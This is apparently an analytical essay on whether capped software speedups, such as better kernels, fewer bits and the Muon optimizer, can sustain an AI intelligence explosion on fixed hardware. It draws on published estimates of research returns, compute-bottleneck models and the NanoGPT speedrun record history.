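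More recent estimates focus on AI. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year and assume that research inputs did too, which gives an *r* of 1. Tadepalli gets 1.07 and lists two estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), one for language models and one for computer vision.

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
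| AI training efficiency, tripling each year | 1 | |
| AI efficiency, mostly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Linear programming (optimization under linear constraints) | 1.1 | |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 | |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
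| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | |
| Algorithms in general | 4 | |

Most of these values are above 1, but they share some weaknesses. The loop depends on how much computing power a laboratory needs to run AI researchers, while the computer vision figures measure the computing power needed to train a model and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much data a model needs. The equation also attributes all progress to researchers' thinking, although the computing power for experiments was growing throughout. Epoch AI concludes that the data are consistent with software improving itself ever faster, but are not strong evidence for it.

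Tadepalli's estimate comes closest to measuring the right thing. Its main source is the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a graduate-level science test. With the effect of better hardware removed, the computation needed fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Tadepalli pools this with three other estimates, mostly of training efficiency, to get 2.5-fold progress a year, while staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. The periods don't match, since the price data start in 2024 and the staffing data in late 2022.

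The estimate of *r* depends heavily on which source is used for the rate of efficiency progress. One of the four pooled figures, about 9% a year, counts only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. Using that figure alone, *r* would be about 0.1. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than knowing all the other inputs in the model combined.

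Eth and Davidson also adjust for what the historical data leave out. Improvements made after the main training run multiply the gains from better training, which might double *r*, and new abilities might double it again. This raises their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then reduce it to between 0.5 and 2 because a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can't keep enlarging its experiments. The final range extends a factor of two on either side of 1, so it gives little guidance on whether the loop would accelerate.

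### Efficiency without new abilities

Davidson and Houlden make similar adjustments one at a time, starting from the computer vision estimate.

| Adjustment | *r* after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows a more capable model | 2.8 |
| Further gains come after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
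| AI systems use up easy improvements before they automate all research | 1.2 |

Each step involves judgement. For the first adjustment, small machine learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden used 2. They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the final value.

They then consider the case where AI researchers become cheaper to run but no more capable. This case matters most for the objection, since a pure speedup adds no ability. They start again from 1.4 and lower it to about 1, because a gain in training efficiency may reduce running costs by a smaller amount. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for other ways of making models cheaper to run, such as storing numbers with fewer bits, removing parameters and reusing earlier results. They conclude that *r* is still fairly likely to be above 1.

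That conclusion is too generous for a laboratory with fixed hardware. The efficiency-only estimate leaves out the two hardware adjustments in the table, which multiply *r* by 3/4 and then by 9/16. Applying them would lower the range from 1–2 to about 0.4–0.8, before accounting for easy improvements running out. Several of the added techniques, such as using fewer bits, also have ceilings, so their returns can't stay at the present level.

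### The Forethought simulation

Davidson and Houlden use their main estimate to simulate what happens after AI takes over all AI research. They assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each as capable as the person and thinking 30 times as fast. With their central values, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together, these changes make progress 15 times as fast, even though the laboratory has 900 times as much research labour.

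Researchers surveyed gave answers of the same order, but Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. After this initial jump, the simulation proceeds one software doubling at a time. Each doubling takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last, where *p* measures how much extra parallel labour helps and has a median of 0.3. They also lower *r* by a fixed amount at every doubling, so that it reaches zero when the software reaches its limit.

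| Progress, in years at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The "recent pace" includes progress from both more computing power and better software. Davidson and Houlden attribute half to each, so three years of progress on fixed chips requires six years' worth of software improvements. Allowing for the time needed to train each new model hardly changes their results. When AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, but that version also uses a higher *r* and more distant limits.

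They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures. Its inputs are very uncertain, and it assumes smooth trends. But it shows that a loop with a ceiling can produce several years of progress in one year.

The simulation supports the objection less than its headline figures suggest, because much of the fast progress it shows comes from the initial jump. With *r* at 1.2 and *p* at 0.3, each doubling of software makes the next only about 3% quicker. Even if *r* never fell, software would have to double 20 times, a millionfold improvement, before progress became twice as fast. With *r* at 2.5, the same speedup would take between five and six doublings. A median laboratory in this model therefore gets a large, sudden speedup followed by very mild acceleration.

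Speedups alone also can't produce the larger bursts of progress. Davidson and Houlden count software as doubling when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system, or when the software improves in another way that is equally useful. They assume that it has recently doubled every three months. Three years of overall progress then takes 24 doublings, or a 17-millionfold improvement. A 4,500-fold speedup provides about 12 doublings, or a year and a half of progress, and an 11-fold speedup provides about five months. These ceilings come from training runs, and the room for speeding up finished models may differ, but it would have to be thousands of times larger to allow three years of progress.

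### Separating speedups from methods

The *r* > 1 condition treats every improvement as the same substance, *A*. To test the objection, it helps to separate efficiency from speedups, *E*, from the level of the learning methods, *M*. Suppose *E* can never exceed a ceiling *E*\*, and that methods improve according to

d*M*/d*t* = *M*^φ (*E* × *C*)^λ

Here *C* is the fixed amount of raw computation, and *E* × *C* is how much research it can support. The exponent *φ* measures how existing methods affect the search for new ones, and growth accelerates only if *φ* is above 1. The equation favors the objection because it assumes that greater efficiency relieves whatever limits research, including any shortage of experimental compute.

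Once *E* reaches its ceiling, the equation becomes

d*M*/d*t* = *E*\*^λ × *M*^φ *C*^λ

The search for new methods now runs *E*\*^λ times as fast as it would without speedups. Like any constant multiplier, this changes when discoveries arrive but not whether progress speeds up or slows down.

With a ceiling of 10 and *λ* at 0.5, the search runs √10, or 3.16, times as fast. A discovery that would have taken ten years takes about 3.2. The factor depends heavily on both numbers:

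| *λ* | Ten-year discovery with a ceiling of 10 | Ten-year discovery with a ceiling of 4,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 years | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 3.2 years | 8 weeks |
| 1 | 1 year | 20 hours |

These figures are for a laboratory that has every speedup from the start. If *E* instead rises steadily from 1 to 10 over two years, with *λ* at 0.5, the ten-year discovery takes about four years.

Suppose three major discoveries would have needed 10, 20 and 40 years of work, one after the other. At 3.16 times the speed, they take 3.2, 6.3 and 12.6 years. The laboratory makes all three in 22 years instead of 70, but each discovery still takes twice as long as the one before.

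A defender of the objection could reply that this leaves out part of the loop. Better methods also make AI researchers cheaper or more capable, so *M* should add to research labour just as *E* does. Replacing *E* × *C* with *E* × *M* × *C*, and writing 1 − *β* for the effect of ideas getting harder to find, gives

d*M*/d*t* = *M*^(1−β+λ) (*E* × *C*)^λ

The exponent of *M* is now above 1 whenever *λ* is larger than *β*. This is the same *r* > 1 condition, applied to methods alone. No capped speedup can make this condition hold, and if it already holds, progress accelerates even without the speedups.

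Some published estimates mix capped speedups with better methods. The price of running a model, for example, falls when engineers write better kernels or use fewer bits, as well as when researchers find better methods. Suppose *r* is 1.2 overall, and capped speedups account for a quarter of the doublings. Once the speedups run out, *r* falls to 0.9, and a loop that had been accelerating begins to slow. Estimates based on the number of operations in training are less affected, because a faster kernel doesn't change that number.

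### Crossing into full automation

The exponents in the two-variable model are fixed, but the objection can succeed if a speedup changes them. Such a change is most likely when AI systems take over all of AI research.

Before that point, making AI systems twice as efficient doesn't double the research effort, because people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by multiplying *r* by two further terms, which measure how much AI capability improves with better algorithms and how much research effort increases with better AI. The loop accelerates when the product of all three is above 1. Suppose *r* is 1.5, but a 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.3% to research effort. The product of all three is then 0.45, so progress slows. If full automation raises that 0.3% to 1%, the product becomes 1.5 and progress accelerates.

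A capped speedup could bring this change forward. If the laboratory would have reached full automation in 20 years without speedups, the tenfold speedup with *λ* at 0.5 would get it there in 6.3 years. The acceleration would begin about 14 years sooner, but it would have begun anyway, so the speedup changes only the date.

In other cases, the speedup could determine whether the change happens at all. A laboratory might need to run at least 10,000 AI researchers at once to replace its staff, while the best methods people could find would let its chips run at most 2,000. A tenfold speedup would let it run 20,000, enough to automate its research, and those AI researchers might find methods that people could not. The speedup would add nothing further to growth once it reached its fixed ceiling, but the laboratory would not have entered the accelerating regime without it.

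How plausible this is depends on whether automation has a sharp threshold. Tadepalli's model has no such threshold. AI systems gradually take over more research tasks, but the share left for people never reaches zero, so efficiency alone can't sustain the loop. Extending AI to more tasks isn't enough on its own either, because the same chips, supplying the same amount of AI labour, then have to cover more of the work.

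Each of the two kinds of progress has its own version of *r*, and in this model both must exceed 1. The baseline values are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the range of tasks. Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges:

| Conditions met | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Only the range of tasks grows fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency grows fast enough | 7% |
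| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only span the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. In this model, an explosion therefore needs efficiency to keep improving, not just to give a temporary boost. But efficiency in Tadepalli's sense includes more than speedups, so the later gains could come from better learning methods after the speedups have run out.

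### Loops that sustain each other

The objection can also hold if new methods keep raising the ceiling on speedups. Speedups would then help the laboratory find new methods, those methods would allow further speedups, and progress on both might accelerate even if neither could accelerate alone.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition for linked loops of this kind. Their model covers research sectors in which progress in one raises the productivity of research in others. The condition, as Cunningham and colleagues present it for AI, uses a table of percentages. Each entry shows how much a 1% rise in one quantity speeds up the improvement of another. Here is an invented example for speedups and methods:

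| | Effect of 1% more efficiency from speedups | Effect of 1% better methods |
|---|---|---|
| On the pace of finding speedups | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| On the pace of finding methods | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The diagonal entries, 0.4 and 0.5, are the strengths of the two separate loops. Both are below 1, so each loop would slow down if the other made no progress.

Now suppose efficiency from speedups grows by 12% a year and methods by 10%. The pace of finding speedups rises by 0.4 × 12% + 0.8 × 10% = 12.8% a year. This is more than the 12% growth in efficiency from speedups, so that growth rate goes up. The pace of finding methods rises by 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 10% = 11% a year, which is more than the 10% growth in methods, so that growth rate goes up too.

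When both diagonal entries are below 1, the test for acceleration is whether the product of the two cross-effects exceeds the product of the amounts by which the diagonal entries fall short of 1. Here the cross-effects give 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the shortfalls give 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so the links are strong enough. Equivalently, the table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number for the strength of the whole system, has to exceed 1.

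| Effect of 1% better methods on the pace of finding speedups | Dominant eigenvalue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | Growth slows |
| 0.4% | 0.90 | Growth slows |
| 0.6% | 1.00 | Growth stays exponential |
| 0.8% | 1.08 | Growth accelerates |

These entries can't stay constant if speedups have a fixed ceiling. Once the laboratory has found every speedup, better methods can no longer increase *E*. Only the methods loop remains, with a strength of 0.5, and growth slows. The system then reduces to the two-variable model with *φ* = 0.5.

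The links can sustain acceleration only if better methods raise the limit on the total speedup fast enough. In this example, that limit has to more than double each time the level of methods doubles. After a thousandfold improvement in methods, the stack's limit would have to be over a thousand times what it was at the start.

That requirement is hard to meet on fixed chips. No learning method can keep a chip busy more than 100% of the time or store a number in less than one bit. Speeding up the code for a new architecture doesn't count if it only recovers the speed the laboratory lost by switching. Methods that let a model skip more operations, or that use larger matrices, could create some room for further speedups, but that room would have to keep growing at the required rate for the two loops to sustain each other.

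Links outside the software loop are easier to imagine. Davidson and colleagues include research in other sectors and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors led to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time, within six years. A laboratory could join this economic loop by selling cheaper AI services and spending the income on chips. Its speedups would then help raise *C*, the raw computation that the two-variable model holds fixed, so the acceleration would no longer come from software alone.

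## Whether cheaper computation removes what limits research

The objection from faster search holds only if research is limited by something that more computation can supply. That assumption is built into the two-variable model, in which efficiency multiplies the whole research effort. But research may be held up by decisions that only people can make, or by the time training runs take to finish. In that case, cheaper computation speeds up the search for learning methods by less than the model predicts.

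### Amdahl's limit on research tasks

Amdahl's formula applies to any process with parts, including research. AI 2027, a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, estimates how long people would need to get from a superhuman AI coder to superintelligence without AI help or more chips. Its median estimates for the three stages add up to about 117 years. The forecast assumes that AI multiplies the pace of research by 5 at the start of the first stage, 25 at the start of the second and 250 at the start of the third. At those speeds, the 117 years shrink to less than two.

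*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that speedups this large require nearly every research activity to speed up. AI research includes cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and doing experiments. In the discussion below the post, its author imagines 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gives little help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work continues at the old speed, and research can speed up at most 100-fold overall.

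A commenter replied that this doesn't fit the forecast's definitions. The forecast's "superhuman AI researcher" can do the best human researcher's job, and a company could run 30 times as many of them at 30 times the speed. Even if these AIs were only as good as people at the ten hard activities, they would do them 30 times faster, which would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000. The commenter also pointed to pure mathematics, which needs almost no experiments. A billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, running at 1,000 times human speed, would probably make progress more than 1,000 times faster, however many tasks mathematics involves.

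The post's author conceded that the objection depended largely on a narrower reading of the milestones, but still expects a period in which AI does some activities too badly for more speed or more copies to help. This is a reason to expect full automation to take longer. Once AI systems can do every task, any remaining limit must come from something else, such as computing power.

For the period before full automation, Tadepalli derives a ceiling on what unlimited AI labour could achieve. If people still have to do a share *h* of the tasks, research capacity can rise above its human-only level by at most a factor of

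(1/*h*)^(1/(1−σ))

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. When *σ* is 0, no task can make up for any other, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's limit.

| Share of tasks left to people | Ceiling with *σ* = 0 | Ceiling with *σ* = 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | about 370 |
| 1% | 100 | about 134,000 |

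So a few unautomated tasks may limit research much less than the example of 200 activities suggests. But cheaper computation only brings the laboratory closer to the ceiling on its speedup, which rises only when AI systems learn to do more of the tasks.

### Labour and experimental compute

Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, which many sceptics consider the real limit. Researchers usually have to test an idea to find out whether it works, and tests need chips. Economists describe this kind of dependence with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

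*Y* = (0.5 × *K*^ρ + 0.5 × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of progress, *K* is experimental compute and *L* is research labour, all set to 1 at today's level. The two weights of 0.5 give the inputs equal importance. The number *ρ* determines how well one input can replace the other, and the elasticity is *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). If *ρ* is negative, the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can do.

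Suppose *ρ* is −0.2 and experimental compute stays at 1. As AI labour grows, *L*^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, which leaves

*Y* = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 2⁵ = 32

With *ρ* at −0.4, the same calculation gives 2^2.5, or about 5.7. Unlimited labour can't push progress past these ceilings.

| AI labour multiplied by | Pace with *ρ* = −0.4 | Pace with *ρ* = −0.2 | Pace with *ρ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
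| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| No limit | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

The ceilings also depend heavily on the weights. With *ρ* at −0.2, a weight of 0.7 on compute lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 6, and a weight of 0.3 raises it to about 410.

The value of −0.4 comes from a 2014 study of US manufacturing, which put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. Researchers at Epoch AI cited the study and argued that an equally strong dependence in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. They also said that they knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

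### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to supply one. They collected 27 observations, one per company per year, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. Computation and labor are probably good substitutes if companies responded by buying a lot more computation per employee, and probably complements if they hardly changed the mix. In their model, a company that minimizes its costs raises its computation per employee by *σ*% when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computation.

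Their first version used the raw amount of research computation and gave a *σ* of 2.58, which makes labour and computation strong substitutes. Their second version counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation became cheaper. This version gave a *σ* of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A *σ* of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

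The difference matters because the conditions for progress to accelerate depend on *σ*. Whitfill and Wu derive three conditions for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, where better algorithms add AI labour but no experimental compute. As before, *φ* measures how existing methods affect the search for new ones, and *λ* measures the benefit of more research effort. *γ* is the weight on computation. The example in the table uses 0.6 for *φ* and 0.5 for both *λ* and *γ*.

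| Elasticity *σ* | What must exceed 1 | Value in the example | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | *φ* + *λ* | 1.1 | Accelerates |
| Exactly 1 | *φ* + (1 − *γ*)*λ* | 0.85 | Slows |
| Below 1 | *φ* | 0.6 | Slows |

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, though that number is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. The assumption also puts training computation on both sides of the second equation, so the equation's close fit to the data is weak evidence for it. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu estimated many wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

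The first result also depends on how the price of computation is calculated. Whitfill and Wu report that their checks gave qualitatively similar answers, but a different price calculation lowered *σ* from 2.58 to 0.89. That is slightly below 1, although the margin of error includes 1. Taken at face value and with equal weights, an estimate of 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 330.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Having AI systems supply the labour would cost less. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

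### More experiments on the same chips

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives many reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck. Several concern the economic estimates, which put *ρ* between about −1.2 and −0.15. Most come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while a software explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Bottlenecks tend to look weaker in estimates over longer periods, perhaps because businesses eventually reorganize around whatever has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize research within weeks.

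Davidson also thinks the implied ceilings are too low. With unlimited superhuman researchers, a laboratory could design much better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every part of its software, so he considers a maximum speedup below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. These thresholds are his informed judgement rather than measurements. He concludes that *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0 and that the choice within this range matters little at first, but the table shows a threefold difference by the time labour has grown 1,000-fold.

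The most important argument on his list is that research needs experiments rather than computation itself. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run both more AI researchers and more experiments on models of a given ability, so both inputs grow together. In the production function, doubling both *K* and *L* doubles *Y*, whatever the value of *ρ*. If efficiency keeps multiplying both inputs, the condition for acceleration becomes *φ* + *λ* > 1 in every row of Whitfill and Wu's table. This is the same *r* > 1 condition that applies to a laboratory with no compute bottleneck.

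A capped speedup eases the limit on research but does not remove it. An 11-fold speedup would raise the ceiling on experiments from 32 to about 350 if it applied equally to every experiment. After that, the number of experiments would stop growing unless researchers found more efficient learning methods.

### Tests at frontier size

A sceptic can reply that the most important experiments are close in size to the largest models, because some ideas work only at large scale. Whitfill and Wu measure the number of these experiments by dividing research computation by training computation. Greater efficiency increases what a laboratory can do with both, so it cancels out of the ratio.

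Suppose a laboratory has 90 units of computation for research and uses 10 for its final training run, and a convincing test needs a tenth as much computation as that run. The laboratory can run 90 tests. With a tenfold speedup, each test uses a tenth as many units, so the laboratory can run 900. But if it uses the same speedup to put ten times as many operations into its final model, each test must also grow tenfold, and the laboratory can again run only 90.

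The laboratory could avoid this by keeping its models the same size for a while and looking for better methods at that size. It would then risk missing improvements that only work in larger models, or choosing methods that stop helping when it trains a larger model.

Davidson's first answer is that researchers might learn to predict full-size results from ever smaller tests. His second is that if the reply were right, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the previous decade. Training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computation, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell significantly, but progress did not slow.

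This is strong evidence against the extreme case where *σ* is zero, because in that case no number of extra researchers could have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, since research staff grew quickly over the same period and may have partly compensated. The evidence also covers the whole world, and the leading laboratories may have lost fewer near-frontier experiments by taking a larger share of the chips.

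There is now some direct evidence that better judgement can get more out of a fixed amount of experimental compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, with up to 40 hours on a single NVIDIA H100 chip for each attempt. The participants only chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did the programming for everyone. The best expert attempts used 2.3 times as much computation as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed to reach the same scores (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). For leading models, this multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

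The final scores, measured relative to the experts', rose much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. The tasks give quick feedback and fit on one chip, so the results don't show that good judgement can replace tests near frontier size. The gain comes from a more capable model, so a faster kernel alone would not provide it.

Davidson's overall estimate is a 10–40% chance that effective training computation could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, despite the bottleneck. The high estimate for all speedups combined is only 4,500-fold, so better learning methods would have to supply the rest.

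### Research that has to happen in order

Adding researchers and experiments speeds up progress only if the extra work can usefully be done in parallel. Standard models allow for some duplication through *λ*, but they treat *λ* as constant, so each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the effort already is. With *λ* at 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress 1,000 times as fast.

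In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. He therefore adds a second input he calls parallelization technology, which consists of the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, this technology or the researchers and equipment.

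Once AI systems do the research, the outcome in his model depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth in research inputs, the usual results still hold. If it improves more slowly than those inputs grow but faster than the technology the researchers are developing, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

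Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and cheaper computation shortens that sequence only if it makes each run finish sooner. Suppose a project needs 100 rounds of experiments, and each round takes a week. If a speedup makes each run finish ten times sooner, the project takes ten weeks instead of 100. If the speedup instead lets each run use a tenth of the chips for the same week, the laboratory can run ten times as many experiments per round, but the 100 rounds still take 100 weeks. Jaffe and Sherburn likewise note that longer runs allow more rounds of learning, while larger clusters allow only more experiments in each round.

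Coordination also limits research, because a million AI researchers need a million useful things to do and have to learn from one another's results. AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and records immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time improvement when machines take over research from people. But current AI systems also tend to share biases, so many copies may pursue the same ideas.

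Nobody knows how much this would slow AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show how large a group can get before extra agents mostly duplicate work, and how much larger it can get with better coordination tools.

### Waiting for the next model

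A laboratory also has to train a new model before it can benefit from most improvements to training. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop its generation time. This can be decades for a new way of making chips, months for a new training method, or seconds for a change to the software that surrounds a model.

If the first generation takes 100 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into 200 days. If every generation takes at least ten days, only a limited number fit into any period. A minimum time therefore rules out infinite capability at a finite date, but it does not rule out acceleration. Once generations take the minimum time, growth keeps accelerating only if each generation improves by a larger percentage than the last. If the percentage stays the same, growth is exponential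 at a steady rate.

Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, and capped speedups are one reason to expect it. Suppose each generation is 50% better than the last and takes 100 days to produce, all of it spent on training. Capability then doubles every 171 days. An 11-fold speedup cuts the generation time to about nine days and the doubling time to about 16 days. Progress is then 11 times faster, but the growth rate has stopped rising. A laboratory that uses the speedup to train larger models instead gets no reduction in training time.

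Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would delay an explosion but not prevent one, partly because a laboratory can shorten its training runs as its algorithms improve. In the note's spreadsheet model, if the first run takes 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months unless the inputs are very extreme. If the first run takes 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long as it would without retraining, and usually more than seven months.

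### Which limits a speedup relieves

For a laboratory with fixed chips, a tenfold constant-factor speedup would affect these limits as follows:

| Limit on research | Effect of a tenfold speedup |
|---|---|
| Number of AI researchers | Ten times as many |
| Experiments of a fixed size | Ten times as many |
| Experiments near frontier size | Up to ten times as many, until the laboratory enlarges its models to match |
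| Time to train a successor | Up to ten times shorter, once |
| Experiments that must follow one another | Faster only if each run finishes sooner |
| Coordination among researchers | No direct effect |
| Tasks that AI systems cannot do | No effect |

The speedup fully relieves the first two limits, although the relief stops growing once the speedup reaches its ceiling. It relieves the next two at most once, and training larger models can undo that relief. The last two remain until AI systems become more capable or researchers find better ways to divide the work.

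## Whether the supply of speedups runs out in practice

All of these effects depend on the laboratory continuing to find speedups. The best public record of such a search is the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each record-setting entry starts from the code of the previous one, so the series shows how improvements accumulate.

### The contest and its rules

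Contestants use eight NVIDIA H100 chips and must reach a prediction error of 3.28 on text the model has not seen. At that error, the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely word fragments. The target comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose 2024 reproduction of the smallest, 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model took the equivalent of 45 minutes.

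Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the project's documentation from early 2025, gives the rules. Contestants may change the architecture, optimizer, batch size and code, but not the stream of text. Because results vary from run to run, contestants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average error meets the target. After the 21st record, the organisers banned a compiler setting that saved about three seconds of training but added 25 minutes of untimed preparation.

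| Date | Record | Minutes | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1 | 45 | 1 |
| October 2024 | 3 | 24.9 | 1.8 |
| November 2024 | 12 | 5.03 | 8.9 |
| January 2025 | 20 | 2.99 | 15 |
| March 2026 | 77 | 1.43 | 31 |
| August 2026 | 92 | 0.665 | 68 |

The last row comes from *Who Moved the Frontier* (Zanolini and Le, 2026), a paper on how to pay contributors to such contests. Training the model took 45 minutes in 2024 and now takes 40 seconds.

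Progress was uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. The plateau could have been mistaken for a sign that the ceiling was close. The record took 14 months to halve from three minutes, then five months to halve again.

Zanolini and Le also calculate how much of the total logarithmic gain came from different stretches of the series. Their shares convert to these factors:

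| Improvements | Combined speedup | Average speedup each |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 6.3 | 20% |
| Next 40 | 3.6 | 3.2% |
| Last 41 | 3.1 | 2.8% |

The average gain fell sharply after the first ten improvements but has hardly fallen since. Individual gains varied a lot. The median was 1.2%, and 32 of the 91 improvements were below 1%.

### Borrowed and invented ideas

In April 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an analysis of the first 77 records. One of its researchers used an AI coding tool to read the code behind each record and classify the source of its main idea.

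| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | A ready-made library of attention kernels | 6.7 |
| Adapted, with significant changes | A pattern of connections between layers, taken from an older type of network | 3.0 |
| Invented in the speedrun | The Muon optimizer | 1.6 |

The three factors multiply to about 32, which matches the overall 31-fold speedup apart from rounding. On a log scale, imported ideas account for more than half of the speedup and inventions for about a seventh. The record that introduced Muon cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a factor of 1.26, so all the other inventions together contributed a factor of only about 1.3.

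The researcher also graded each idea by how obvious it was. Shallow changes included adjusting a setting or upgrading a library. Moderate ones, such as changing the batch size in three phases during training, required some expertise. A deep change was a new idea or an unexpected use of an old one, and a breakthrough was new research that others went on to adopt widely. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, and the deeper ones multiplied that by about 1.5 to reach the full 31-fold speedup.

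A record can get a low grade even if the research behind it was hard. Record 12 cut the time by 30%, mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for writing attention code. The tool is sophisticated, but other people had built it, and the contestants only had to adopt it.

A contest that depended entirely on borrowed ideas should slow down once it has caught up with published research. The speedrun did slow down, but contestants also began inventing more. Muon was the only invention in the first 20 records, while a third of the later records were inventions. Record 58, for example, introduced a form of attention with no clear precedent. This is evidence that the supply of speedups does not run out early, although the later inventions brought much smaller gains than the early borrowed ideas.

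### How Muon works

Muon is the clearest example of a learning method in the series. An optimizer's proposed adjustments to each layer form a matrix, which can be split into directions, each with its own strength. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths nearly equal.

It first scales the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1. It then replaces each strength *s* with

3.4445*s* − 4.775*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵

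and repeats this five times. A direction with a strength of 0.1 ends at 0.71, and one with a strength of 0.01 ends at 0.70. The second was ten times weaker but now has almost the same influence on the model. Computing the directions exactly would take too long, but Muon can apply this formula to the whole matrix using only matrix multiplications, which the chips do quickly.

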